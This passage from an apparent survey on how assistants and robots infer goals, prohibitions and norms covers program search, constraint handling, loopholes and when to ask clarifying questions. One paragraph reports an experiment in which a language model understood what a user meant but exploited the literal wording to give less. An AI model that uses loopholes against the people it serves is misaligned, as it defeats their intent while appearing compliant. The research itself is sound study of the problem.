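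Nobody can list every Python program, so a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, proposes candidates after seeing one to three demonstrations. A planner then scores each candidate by how sensible the demonstrations would have been if that program were the goal. It applies the noisily rational rule twice, first to the choice of plan and then to the movements that carry it out. The vision-language model uses the scores, and details such as which constraints failed, to propose better programs.

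The planner also replaces the assumption that people satisfy an irrelevant clause half the time with an estimate. It generates many efficient ways of doing the task while ignoring the clause and measures how many satisfy it anyway. Suppose that only 5% of the efficient ways to put a mug on a coaster keep the mug upright throughout. A demonstration that does so favours "keep it upright" by 20 to 1. Almost all the efficient ways avoid the ceiling, so a demonstration that avoids it provides almost no evidence for "never touch the ceiling".

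Zandonati and colleagues tested this on 35 simulated tasks, comparing it with the same vision-language model without the planner's scores. The figures show how often the inferred program led to the right behaviour in a new scene:

| Tasks | Demonstrations | With the planner's scores | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places and order | 1 | 30% | 19% |
| Places and order | 3 | 59% | 22% |
| Also conditions, counting or filtering | 3 | 24% | 14% |

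The last row shows that a system may fail to find an objective even when it can express it. On a real robot arm, the system found the right program for three of four tasks. Its planned behaviour succeeded in 42% of new scenes after one demonstration and 57% after three. Without the planner's scores, the success rate after three demonstrations was 10%. The system ultimately keeps only the best program and discards the other candidates' probabilities, so the robot can't tell how close the alternatives were.

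Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, use programs to predict what people do, without inferring what they want. They argue that much everyday behaviour follows scripts, such as waiting for a green light before crossing. A language model writes candidate scripts and aims for short ones, since shorter programs get a higher prior. Each script predicts one action at every step, with a small probability $\varepsilon$ that the person does something else:

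$$P(\lambda \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\lambda)\prod_t P(a_t \mid o_t, \lambda)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the script, $a_t$ is the person's action and $o_t$ is what the person observed. With six possible actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the action the script predicts has probability 0.9 and each other action has probability 0.02. A script that is right on nine steps out of ten is about 2,000 times as likely as one that is right on seven. Under a prior that halves with each added symbol, the worse script would have to be 11 symbols shorter to have about the same posterior probability.

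In a grid world, this method predicted people's next moves about as well as other people did. The test suited the method because the ten people observed were acting out scripts from the researchers, such as patrolling the grid. The inferred scripts also predicted behaviour on new maps better than the other methods.

An assistant needs more than a script. If someone always walks through the garden because the hall light is broken, a script can reproduce the detour without representing the reason for it. An assistant that had inferred the goal could fix the light.

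In both studies, the system learns mainly from behaviour. Zandonati and colleagues' learner never receives a description of the task, so language contributes only through the vision-language model's general knowledge of what people tend to want. Jha and colleagues also tried having the language model describe the observations in English before writing code. This made little difference in the grid world and reduced accuracy in a household simulator, probably because the descriptions left out details. An assistant could also learn from an instruction $u$ by multiplying in another likelihood, $P(u \mid \text{program})$, but neither study does this.

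### Choosing a hypothesis space

| | Feature weights | Temporal logic | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they express | Trade-offs between features | Order, repetition and conditions, for a fixed list of statements | The same for any number of objects, plus counting and sorting |
| Search | Adjusts a list of numbers | Samples or enumerates formulas | Needs something to propose candidates |
| Graded preferences | Yes | No, apart from safety margins in signal temporal logic | Possible, if the program returns a number |
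| What one utterance leaves open | Many combinations of weights | Also order, scope, and once or for ever | Also which rule picks out the objects |

Search quickly becomes slow. On a desktop computer of the time, Shah and colleagues' search took 10 minutes with five demonstrations and 90 minutes with 50 in simulated tasks. An earlier method that tried formulas in order of length hadn't finished after 24 hours when it was allowed five clauses. Shah and colleagues' template saves time partly by excluding some formulas. **G F** water is one of them, so the model couldn't learn to keep watering from any amount of evidence.

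The lack of graded preferences is a more serious problem for an assistant. LTL gives 0 both to a robot that misses one required watering and to a robot that never waters. Signal temporal logic gives each trajectory a number, but that number measures how narrowly the robot satisfied the formula, such as how close it came to a forbidden area. When a formula joins two goals with "and", the number is the lower of the two scores, so doing better on the higher-scoring goal doesn't raise it.

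Averaging over formulas can make matters worse. After "water the plants" in the earlier example, the assistant is 80% sure that one watering is enough, so a single watering has an expected reward of 0.80, assuming that the soil dries out again. Watering forever satisfies all three formulas and has an expected reward of 1, so the assistant never stops. None of the formulas penalizes unnecessary watering. The simplest repair is to subtract a penalty for time and water, which reintroduces feature weights alongside the formula. Zandonati and colleagues' planner combines the two similarly by preferring movements with lower penalties among those that satisfy the task.

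A richer space also lets more hypotheses fit the same evidence. "Set the table" is compatible with all 40,320 orders for putting down eight pieces, and with the order not mattering. The number of programs that can fit is unlimited. If a person puts one red cup in the sink, the rule might be about red things, cups, dirty things or whatever was nearest the edge. Zandonati and colleagues note that the search breaks down without a prior for choosing among such programs.

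An instruction such as "put the red ones in the sink" immediately eliminates the rule about cups. One remark that the cutlery can be put down in any order would have eliminated the rule about the fork, which remained after 71 demonstrations.

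## Prohibitions, rules and norms

"Put the red cup on the shelf" gives a robot much more information than "don't put the red cup on the table". In a kitchen with ten places for a cup, the first instruction leaves one possible place and the second leaves nine. If all ten were equally likely beforehand, the first carries $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits about where the cup should go, and the second carries 0.15. A prohibition rules out some behaviour but leaves the goal almost as uncertain as before, so a robot can obey "do not go into the water" by standing still.

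When the principal prohibits an act, the robot can also infer that she thought it likely or tempting, because speaking takes effort. Suppose that without the prohibition the robot would do the act with probability $q$, that the act would harm her by $L$, and that speaking takes effort $e$. The prohibition is then worth $qL - e$ to her. With $L = 10$, $e = 1$ and a 40% chance that the robot would use the table, it is worth 3. Sticking the cup to the ceiling might be just as bad, but if she thinks the chance of that is one in a thousand, a warning is worth −0.99 and she stays silent.

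An owner's silence about an action doesn't mean she permits it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a cleaning robot that must not knock over the television, even if the television stands on the best route. An owner who never imagined that the robot would try this won't have mentioned it.

### Which cups the rule covers

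"Don't put the red cup on the table" may apply to this cup, all red cups or all cups. In this invented example, the assistant gives the three readings equal prior probability. The sentence has a low likelihood under the all-cups reading, because someone who minds all cups would usually say "no cups on the table". Its likelihood is also reduced under the this-cup reading, since the speaker would often just point and say "not that one".

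| Reading | Likelihood of the sentence | Posterior | After she puts a blue cup on the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| This cup only | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Red cups | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| All cups | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 |

The blue cup rules out the third reading, and dividing the probabilities of the other two by their sum of 0.9 gives the last column. Her action is not evidence about whether a second red cup would be acceptable, so the ratio between the first two readings stays at 3.5 to 1.

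The zero assumes that she always follows her own rule, but she may trust herself with cups near the edge and not trust the robot. If the assistant thinks there is an even chance that a ban on all cups would apply only to the robot, the blue cup halves the weight of the all-cups reading instead of eliminating it, and the posterior for that reading is 0.05. The likelihoods also depend on what else is in the kitchen. If there is one red cup among several blue ones, "red" may only identify the cup, as "JetBlue" could identify a flight, and the first reading would deserve a likelihood above 0.2.

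Children exploit uncertainty about what a prohibition covers. *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning* (Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman, 2021) includes a parent's account of a child who heard "Stop jumping on that couch" and moved to the other couch.

### Hard constraints and finite penalties

A *hard constraint* removes the forbidden behaviour from the robot's options, however much the robot could gain from it. A *finite penalty* subtracts a fixed amount for each violation, so a large enough gain can outweigh the penalty.

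Penalties make it easy to handle a rule that may not exist. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the principal forbids it to cross the new carpet. Breaking a real prohibition would reduce her reward by 100, and the short cut would add 5. The expected loss from crossing is 0.3 × 100 = 30, which is more than the gain of 5, so the robot should go round even though the rule probably doesn't exist. With these numbers, it should cross only if the probability of the rule is below 5/100 = 0.05.

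A hard constraint has no such break-even point. If the robot treated every possible prohibition as absolute, it could hardly move, because almost anything might be forbidden, so the designer must choose a probability below which the robot ignores a rule. With a cut-off of 0.95, the robot would cross the carpet and lose 25 on average.

Yang and colleagues use a third option, which is to limit the total cost of violations. Their agent looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

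$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C(s_t,a_t,x)\Big] \le h(x)$$

$R$ is the reward, $C$ is the cost of violating the verbal constraint $x$, $h(x)$ is the limit, and $\gamma$ gives later steps less weight. The limit applies to the average cost across runs, so the agent may exceed it on some runs.

They object that large penalties can make training unstable or teach an agent to refuse to move. If moving earns 3 but carries a 1% chance of slipping into lava, a penalty of 1,000 makes standing still the better choice, while a limit of 0.01 violations on average still allows the agent to move. A limit can also allow a set number of violations, as in one of their constraints, which lets the agent walk on lava "but only up to 5 times". A fixed penalty per step can't represent that, because if the fifth step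 is worth the penalty, an equally profitable sixth step is too.

Limits also transfer to new tasks better than penalties do. A penalty of 4 per step keeps an agent off the lava when the prize beyond it is worth 3, but not when it is worth 30. However, an agent with a limit respects it even when the principal would gladly make an exception, and it can tell a trivial rule from a vital one only by the numbers it was given.

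### Learning rules by watching others

Many rules go unspoken because everyone is expected to know them. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, model a newcomer who infers such rules from what others do. (A Markov game is a setting in which several agents act in turn or together, each with its own reward.) The newcomer assumes that everyone else knows and mostly follows the same norms while pursuing their own interests. This *shared-norms* assumption lets the newcomer pool evidence from the whole group without having to work out what each agent believes the norms are.

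The agents live in a simulated orchard beside a river. They earn reward by eating apples, which grow back more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Some norms are prohibitions, such as not taking apples from someone else's territory. Others are obligations with a deadline, such as a cleaner's duty to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30% polluted.

The newcomer sees every agent's position and actions. To score a candidate norm, it works out how valuable each action would be to an agent following that norm, then uses the noisily rational rule with $\beta = 1$ to find how likely the observed action was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that taking a neighbour's apple is worth 1 without a norm and −2 with one, and walking past is worth 0. An agent walks past 27% of the time without the norm and 88% of the time with it. Each observation of an agent walking past therefore raises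 the odds in favour of the norm by a factor of 3.3, because the agent has given up something it would otherwise want. Five such observations raise the norm's probability from 0.05 to 0.95, and one theft then lowers it to 0.76.

In the main test, three experienced agents followed five norms, and the newcomer considered 68 candidates. Within 300 steps it had learned most of the five, whereas earlier methods based on trial and error and punishment needed millions of steps. On average it found 83% of the true norms, but only 32% of the norms it believed in were real, or about four real norms and nine false ones. That share had been 47% a quarter of the way through, so watching for longer added false norms as well as true ones.

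Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan trace some of these errors to what they call accidentally fulfilled prohibitions. Because the cleaners kept the river fairly clean, nobody moved while it was more than 55% polluted, and the newcomer concluded that moving then was forbidden. This resembles the dinner-table clause about never touching the ceiling. The newcomer also updated each norm separately to save computation, so it could attribute the same behaviour to several overlapping rules.

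The newcomer made the opposite mistake with a farmer's duty to pay a cleaner in apples. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay and often failed, so the newcomer's confidence in the norm reached only 0.4. When new agents replaced old ones, the group forgot its obligations even if each agent lived for 600 steps, while prohibitions passed to the next generation even with lifespans of only 50.

All the evidence in these experiments is behaviour. No agent states a norm or punishes anyone for breaking one. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan leave learning from language to future work, and suggest that a language model could supply probabilities over norms given a sentence. Language and behaviour would complement each other as evidence. Being told "Farmers must pay their cleaners" would have established the duty that was not revealed by behaviour. In the earlier example, watching someone put down a blue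 cup settled a question of scope that language had left open.

When their agents are unsure which norms apply, they follow either every norm whose probability is above a cut-off or a set of norms sampled from the posterior every few steps. Both methods avoid averaging over every possible set of norms. But a robot that sampled its rules would cross the new carpet 70% of the time, so neither method suits rules with severe penalties.

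### Rules stated in words

In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, crowdworkers wrote the rules as sentences, 984 for a grid world and 2,381 for a simulated robot. Some rules set a budget or a minimum distance, and others depend on the past, such as "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass." An *interpreter* network reads the sentence, marks the forbidden squares in view, and predicts how many visits the rule allows. A second network uses these outputs to choose actions. During training, the agent is penalized whenever it breaks a rule, so it learns what the words mean partly from its violations.

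Yang and colleagues then changed the grid world task so that a key that had been worth 3 was worth −3, and gave the agent wordings it had never seen. The agent earned up to 11 times as much reward as existing methods and broke rules up to 1.8 times less often, but the researchers considered the benchmark far from solved.

Later systems start from language models that can already interpret most rules. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) uses such a model to infer the cost of a violation, so no expert has to write a cost function. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) proposes the same translation from rule to cost for agents that produce text, with "Do not reveal private data" as an example. Yang and colleagues assume that each sentence has exactly one correct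 cost function. An agent built on that assumption would have to pick one reading of the red-cup rule and could not lower its confidence in that reading when the blue cup appeared.

*Tell Robot What Not to Do* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. In simulation, one of these models, π0.5, carried out 92.8% of ordinary instructions but only 2.6% of those with an exclusion, such as "place any food except the chips on the plate". With a hamburger, fries and chips on offer, a robot that ignored the instruction and picked a food at random would choose correctly two times in three. The much lower score suggests that naming an object makes the robot more likely to choose it.

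Li and colleagues fixed most of this by adding small layers that push the model's internal representation of a negated instruction towards that of a permitted alternative. The success rate rose to 88.5% in simulation and from 12.4% to 88.8% on a real arm, with almost no loss on ordinary instructions. However, the training covered a given set of negated instructions and specified which alternatives each one allowed, so the result is weaker evidence of how the robot would handle prohibitions it wasn't trained on.

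Text-only models can have similar trouble. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 2,500 questions that each had one natural answer and told it not to use that answer, as in naming the capital of France without saying "Paris". The model broke the rule 5% of the time when it had been unlikely to use the word anyway, and 44% of the time when the word had been very likely. In most failures, the instruction reduced the word's probability too little, but in 27% it made the word more probable. People tend to forbid what they think is tempting, so a model with this weakness fails most often on the prohibitions people are most likely to give.

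Other tests are more encouraging. *Don't Say It!* (2026) had language models play Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using certain obvious clues. Without a ban, only 25% to 34% of descriptions happened to avoid the forbidden words. Telling the models about the ban cut errors substantially, and blocking the words during generation made compliance nearly perfect. Blocking is a hard constraint, but it works only because software can recognise a forbidden word. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) found that "do not use", "avoid" and "exclude" led to different patterns of compliance with the same requirement, although a listener who compared their meanings would treat them alike.

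### Exceptions, purposes and loopholes

If a restaurant bans dogs to stop unruly pets from disturbing customers, a well-trained guide dog violates the rule's text but not its purpose, and a naughty pet monkey does the opposite. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, put cases like these to 115 people and to language models. Text and purpose both affected people's judgments of whether someone had broken the rule, as well as every model's. This held for cases written after the models' training, so memory of published studies can't explain it. Giving models more time to reason usually made no difference, but it shifted the judgments of GPT-oss and Claude Sonnet 5 towards the rule's purpose.

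People also make exceptions to rules whose purpose nobody has stated. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, asked 301 people about 25 reasons for jumping a queue. Approval varied by degrees, so neither "never jump the queue" nor a simple list of exemptions could explain it. They suggest that people may let a customer go to the front for tap water but not for a soda, even if both take equally long. Of the questions they asked about each case, the one whose answers correlated best with approval was how much worse off people would be if everyone in that situation did the same. The correlation doesn't prove that people reason this way, but an assistant could use the question as a test when considering an exception.

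The case for inferring a command's purpose is strongest when someone obeys its words in bad faith. Bridgers and colleagues describe a girl who doesn't want to tidy up. When her mother says she doesn't want to see anything on the floor, the girl piles her toys on the bed. In their survey, parents reported this kind of behaviour in 60% of 425 children, typically starting at five or six. Adults expected a child who used a loophole to get into less trouble than one who openly disobeyed, presumably because the child might have misunderstood. But Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2023), in *Skirting the Sacred*, found that a moral violation makes an intentional misunderstanding worse.

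A listener can use a loophole only if they understand what the speaker meant and want something else. Bridgers and colleagues propose a model in which the listener first infers the intended meaning, as in Rational Speech Acts. If acting on that meaning would serve the listener badly, they reweight the possible readings by how useful each would be to them. An assistant that maximises the principal's expected reward never has a reason to do this reweighting, though it may still act on the wrong reading by mistake.

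Good inference alone doesn't provide this protection, because an assistant can infer a command's purpose correctly and still not adopt it. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told language models to keep as many objects, such as gold rings, as possible while complying with a user, who then asked for "some". Llama-3.1-70B always answered correctly that the user wanted more than one, yet handed over a single object in 318 of 480 trials. However, the researchers had given it the conflicting goal, and several other models gave away more.

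There is also a good case for applying a rule as written. The assistant may guess the purpose wrongly, and the costs of its two possible mistakes may differ greatly. Suppose a household bans shoes indoors and a visitor arrives in brand-new ones. The robot is 90% sure that the rule is there to keep out dirt, in which case an exception saves the visitor a small nuisance worth 1. If the rule protects a soft floor from scratches, an exception costs 100. Allowing the shoes has an expected value of 0.9 − 10 = −9.1, so the robot should ask the visitor to take them off. A barefoot visitor with muddy feet breaks no rule, but the robot should still offer a towel. With these stakes, a probable purpose is enough to extend the rule and not enough to suspend it. (A robot that extended every rule would end up with as many false prohibitions as the newcomer in the orchard.)

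Discretion can also be inconsistent, and a principal can't rely on a prohibition if its enforcement depends on which other rules are listed with it. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) had language models judge whether the same behaviour broke a rule, first with the rule alone and then with the rule inside a full set. Between 65% and 79% of rules got significantly different verdicts, and nearly all the changes were towards leniency. Many of the changes involved style, where another rule may fairly take priority, but one of the affected rules was to respect the letter and spirit of instructions.

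The principal's reason for giving a prohibition also affects when the robot should make an exception. If she forbade the robot to enter her study because she expected it to see some advantage in going in, she had probably already considered the advantage it now sees. The robot's own view that entering would be useful is therefore a poor reason to make an exception. Smoke from under the door is a much better reason, because she is unlikely to have had a fire in mind when she gave the order.

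## Acting and asking while the goal is uncertain

A robot that sees smoke coming from under the study door has no time to ask whether the ban still holds, but most instructions leave time for a question. Suppose the principal asks for a hot drink, and the robot's posterior is 0.6 for tea and 0.4 for coffee. The right drink, made straight away, is worth 10 to her. She would put up with coffee if she wanted tea, but tea is no use if she wanted coffee to stay awake.

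| What the robot does | If she wants tea | If she wants coffee | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes tea | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Makes coffee | 4 | 10 | 6.4 |
| Boils water and sets out both | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Waits until she takes down a jar herself | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Asks which she wants | 9 | 9 | 9 |

A robot that acts on the likeliest goal makes tea. One that maximises expected reward but can't ask makes coffee, because wrongly making coffee loses less reward. Setting out both has a lower expected reward than making coffee, but a designer who cared most about the worst case would choose it over making either drink. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' puzzle with two red doors, the door that served both gems was also the best on average. Asking is better than all the other options here, but if she disliked interruptions so much that a question reduced the reward by more than 3.6, the robot should make coffee.

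Waiting does badly in this table because of the delay, but it can be sensible when the principal is about to reveal her goal anyway. *MindZero* (2026) describes the trade-off for a helper that watches someone build with blocks. A helper that commits too early may work towards the wrong goal and have to change course, while one that commits too late has little left to help with.

### Why minimising expected cost never leads to a question

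CLIPS picks the action with the lowest expected cost, but it has no reason to ask questions because it estimates that cost with QMDP, an approximation from *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995). For each goal, QMDP takes an action's cost to be that of doing it now and then following the best plan for that goal. A robot can only follow that plan if it knows the goal, so QMDP assumes that the uncertainty will "magically disappear" after the next action, as *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) puts it. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) describes the same step as swapping a minimum and an average. The robot should find the one course of action with the lowest average cost, but it instead averages the costs of the best plan for each goal.

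Suppose the principal wants either a mug from the left cupboard (probability 0.6) or a plate from the right one (0.4). Fetching the wrong thing wastes five steps: two to the cupboard, one to take the thing out and two back. Asking a question counts as one step. QMDP evaluates only the next move. A first step to the left wastes two steps if she wants the plate, one out and one back, so its expected waste is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 steps, which is less than the one step for asking. The second step has the same expected waste, and taking out the mug has an expected waste of only 0.4 steps. So the robot fetches the mug without asking, and wastes 0.4 × 5 = 2 steps on average.

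Increasing the penalty for a wrong step wouldn't help. QMDP would rate standing still for a turn at least as highly as asking, since it assumes the robot will know the goal next turn either way.

In some settings the assumption does little harm. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) adopts it deliberately for a robot that helps while a person is steering it, because the person's input keeps supplying information and frequent questions would be annoying. In the cupboard example, if the principal calls out as soon as the robot sets off the wrong way, a wrong guess really does add only two steps, and setting off is better than asking. If she is in another room, it adds five. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and suggest that assistants plan over their own future beliefs, accounting for what each action would reveal.

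### What a question is worth

The *value of information* is the improvement the robot expects in its decision once it has heard the answer. The idea has a long history in interface design. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) cites Horvitz's principles for systems that share work with a user, one of which is to use dialogue to resolve key uncertainties while taking the cost into account. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write it for language-model agents as

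$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_g b(g)\,U(g,a) \qquad \text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

Here $b$ is the current posterior, $U(g,a)$ is the value of action $a$ if the goal is $g$, and $b_y$ is the posterior after the answer $y$ to question $q$. The agent asks the question with the highest value if that value exceeds the penalty for asking it, and otherwise it acts.

In the cupboard example, guessing loses 2 steps on average. A truthful answer saves those 2 steps, and asking the question takes 1, so asking loses 1 step in all. If the chance of guessing wrong is $e$, guessing loses $5e$ steps on average, so asking is better whenever $e$ is above 0.2. If one answer in ten is wrong, asking loses another 0.5 steps on average, and the break-even value of $e$ rises to 0.3.

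These thresholds depend on the stakes. If the wrong object wasted 50 steps, a question that gets a truthful answer would be worth asking whenever the probability of error was above 0.02. An agent that always asks until it reaches a fixed confidence level, such as 90%, can't be right in both cases. Dong and colleagues tested this with a guessing game in which naming one of 100 animals earned 1 point and diagnosing one of 15 diseases earned 10. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.05 per question, their agent scored 5.01, against 3.65 for the best hand-tuned rule. Across all their tests, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned rule in 18 of 20 conditions.

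When each question carried a penalty of 0.20, though, their agent scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. An agent that valued its questions correctly would do no worse on average than one that asked nothing, so theirs must have overestimated the value of some questions. The model's confidence also matched its accuracy less well for diseases than for animals.

*Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses the same theory to model when people ask clarifying questions. In its model, uncertainty and stakes multiply each other, so being unsure matters most when a mistake would have serious consequences.

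### Information that doesn't help

Many systems ask the question that reduces uncertainty most, which is not always the most useful one. If the principal owns eight mugs and the robot has no idea which she would like, asking about the mug yields 3 bits of information, while asking "tea or coffee?" yields just under 1. But if any mug will do, the answer about mugs does not help the robot.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of an assistant that keeps a small set of weighted guesses about what the user wants. The first version rates questions by how much they should improve the result, and the second by how much they should reduce uncertainty. On ambiguous factual questions, using the small model Llama-3.1-8B, the first version reached its best score of 0.55 out of 1 with 5.6 questions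 per conversation. The second asked up to nine and stayed below 0.54. The difference in quality is small, so the main benefit of the first version is that it saves the user time.

Their assistant also accounts for the possibility that the user will correct it. When users could reject an answer and explain why, it scored 0.56 to 0.57 with only two to four questions and corrections in total. The other methods asked more questions in this setting, even though they had less need to. But corrections only work if the robot can recognise them. No move by the person can correct the robot at Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's inference ceiling, but her answer to a spoken question could.

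In a simulated kitchen where users had hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk, the value-based assistant satisfied 56% to 59% of those preferences. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. The users in all these tests were simulated, so they were probably more patient than real users.

The assistant also looks only one question ahead. Suppose an object is equally likely to be in any of four drawers. A wrong guess reduces the reward by 5, and leaving the principal to find the object herself reduces it by 2. Each question reduces it by 0.5 and rules out half the drawers. After one question, guessing would still lose 2.5 on average, so the assistant would still leave the search to her, and the question looks worthless. Two questions would identify the drawer for a total loss of 1.

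### BALI's questions in the kitchen

Ghose and colleagues also gave their kitchen robot a way to ask questions. Their method, BALI (Bidirectional Action–Language Inference), goes through the same cycle on each of the robot's turns:

1. A language model updates its open-ended list of likely dishes and scores each one.
2. If the robot is uncertain enough, it asks a question and adds the answer to the person's stated preferences.
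3. The robot builds a tree of possible next actions, alternating between the person and itself, and prunes unlikely branches. It scores each action by how well it suits the likely dishes and the stated preferences, then takes the first action on the best branch.

The robot asks when

$$\frac{H}{\log n} > C(t)$$

where $H = -\sum_g P(g)\log P(g)$ is the *entropy* of its beliefs and $n$ is the number of dishes it is considering. The left side is 1 when all the dishes are equally likely and 0 when the robot is certain. $C(t)$ is the cost of interrupting, which is highest just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum. With two dishes at 0.6 and 0.4, the left side is 0.97, and at 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.47. If the minimum cost were 0.5, the robot would eventually ask in the first case and never in the second. It picks the question that should reduce the entropy most. "Should the dish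 be warm or chilled?" is a good one if the candidates are oatmeal and a parfait.

This rule ignores how serious a mistake would be, so the robot would ask about a garnish as readily as about an allergy. The results suggest that this matters. In the simulated cooking sessions, asking questions raised the share of steps at which BALI's best guess was right from 57.5% to 75.2%, but mistakes, each a wasted step, fell only from 4.9 to 4.1 per session. With a larger language model, the figures with questions were 78.9% and 3.1. The robot asked 1.94 questions on average, so even the larger improvement saved slightly less than one wasted step per question, and someone who minds a question as much as a wasted step would have been better off without the questions.

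Ghose and colleagues also ran three trials with a real robot arm and people from their research group. One participant wanted "something healthy" and fetched vegetables, which fitted several dishes. The robot asked whether she would use the pan or the bowl. When she answered "The bowl," it helped her make a salad but took one wrong step. It needed 12 to 14 seconds of computation at each turn.

A robot can also seek information without speaking. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), the robot chooses actions that lead to situations where the person's next move depends most on her goal. In the kitchen, it might put the pan and the bowl within reach and see which she takes. When Ghose and colleagues gave the robot a full list of recipes, a method of this kind made 2.1 mistakes per session without using language, close to the 1.9 that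 BALI made without asking questions.

### How overconfidence stops the questions

Under all these rules, the robot uses its own posterior to decide whether to ask. An overconfident robot therefore makes more mistakes and also undervalues the questions that would have prevented them.

One reason a robot may act when it should check is that it assumes too high a $\beta$. Suppose that the mug and the plate are equally likely at first, and that asking for the right one is worth 1 more to the principal than asking for the wrong one. If she asks for the mug and her true $\beta$ is 1, the probability that she wants it is 0.73, so the chance of error is 0.27 and the robot should check. A robot that assumes $\beta = 2$ calculates a probability of 0.88 and fetches the mug, which loses 1.35 steps on average, while checking would lose 1.

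A robot with the wrong $\beta$ can also ask the wrong kind of question. Ghosal and colleagues found that a robot learns more from asking people to compare two trajectories when they are unreliable, and more from asking for a demonstration when they are reliable. A robot that overestimates people's reliability will therefore request demonstrations and then misinterpret them. Ghosal and colleagues' remedy is to estimate $\beta$ beforehand, which they did with only 20 pieces of feedback.

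A missing hypothesis has a similar effect, because the probabilities of the listed goals have to add up to one. Suppose the robot considers only tea and coffee, equally likely, and the principal asks for "something milky and sweet". She would say this 4% of the time if she wanted coffee and 0.4% if she wanted tea. Neither goal explains her words well, but the posterior for coffee is 0.91. If the robot also considers "something else", with a prior of 0.1 and a likelihood of 20%, coffee drops to 0.45, "something else" gets 0.50, and the robot has good reason to ask.

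BALI and the assistant built by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues both deal with this by having a language model propose new goals during the conversation. That helps if the model proposes the right one. But Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant keeps five guesses at a time and rescales their weights to sum to one, so any other goal gets zero weight. The form of the question matters too. Dong and colleagues restrict their agent to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions to make the value easier to compute, but an open question such as "What would you like?" works better for someone who wants cocoa.

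### Repeated evidence

The principal may say "the mug, please" three times because the robot hasn't moved. If the robot treats these as independent observations, with $\beta = 1$, it multiplies the same likelihood ratio three times. Its confidence rises from 0.73 to 0.95 and it no longer asks, although it has learned nothing new. If she repeats the request after the robot has picked up a plate, the repetition is new evidence, because she is responding to a mistake.

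Physical corrections raise the same problem. Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, describe a two-armed robot carrying a bag of groceries. A person can push only one arm at a time, and pushing one away from an obstacle also moves it toward the other arm. A robot that interprets each push separately wrongly infers that the person wants to squeeze the bag. They instead use a single likelihood for the whole sequence of pushes, and people who tried this method conveyed what they wanted better than with separate updates.

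Repeats are often only partly independent. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much evidence three agreeing reports from one source provide when each is right 65% of the time. The last two columns apply their figures to the cupboards, assuming equal priors and that a truthful answer is available.

| Correlation between the reports | Worth this many independent reports | Posterior | Should the robot ask? |
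|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.86 | No |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.74 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.69 | Yes |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.65 | Yes |

Shao and colleagues found that telling a language model to count each source once helps only under some conditions. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their answers moved further from the correct posterior. Claude Haiku 5.5 improved when the reports were pure copies and got worse when they were independent.

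Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, instead trained two small language models to update their answers when a report added new evidence but not when it only relayed old evidence. With ordinary training, eight relayed reports shifted the models' log-odds by about 1 on average, enough to raise a belief from 0.73 to 0.88. The new training cut that shift by about 90%, and the models still responded to new evidence. However, every report in these tests stated whether it was a relay or a new observation. When a principal repeats a command, she rarely says whether she thinks the robot didn't hear it or is doing the wrong thing, so the robot has to infer her reason as well.

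## Language models as parts of a Bayesian interpreter

The designers of most of these models wrote down every goal the principal might have and what each sentence could mean. They also had to write a transition model, which specifies how each action changes the world. Hosseynzadeh and colleagues count this requirement among the reasons such systems don't extend to open-ended instructions. The goals alone can be too many to list. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* notes that nine to eleven lettered blocks can spell between 150 and 800 English words.

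A language model can take over much of this work and leave the updating to Bayes' rule. It can supply the likelihood by scoring how probable the principal's words are under each goal, propose goals that the designer left out, and write the model of the situation that a planner needs.

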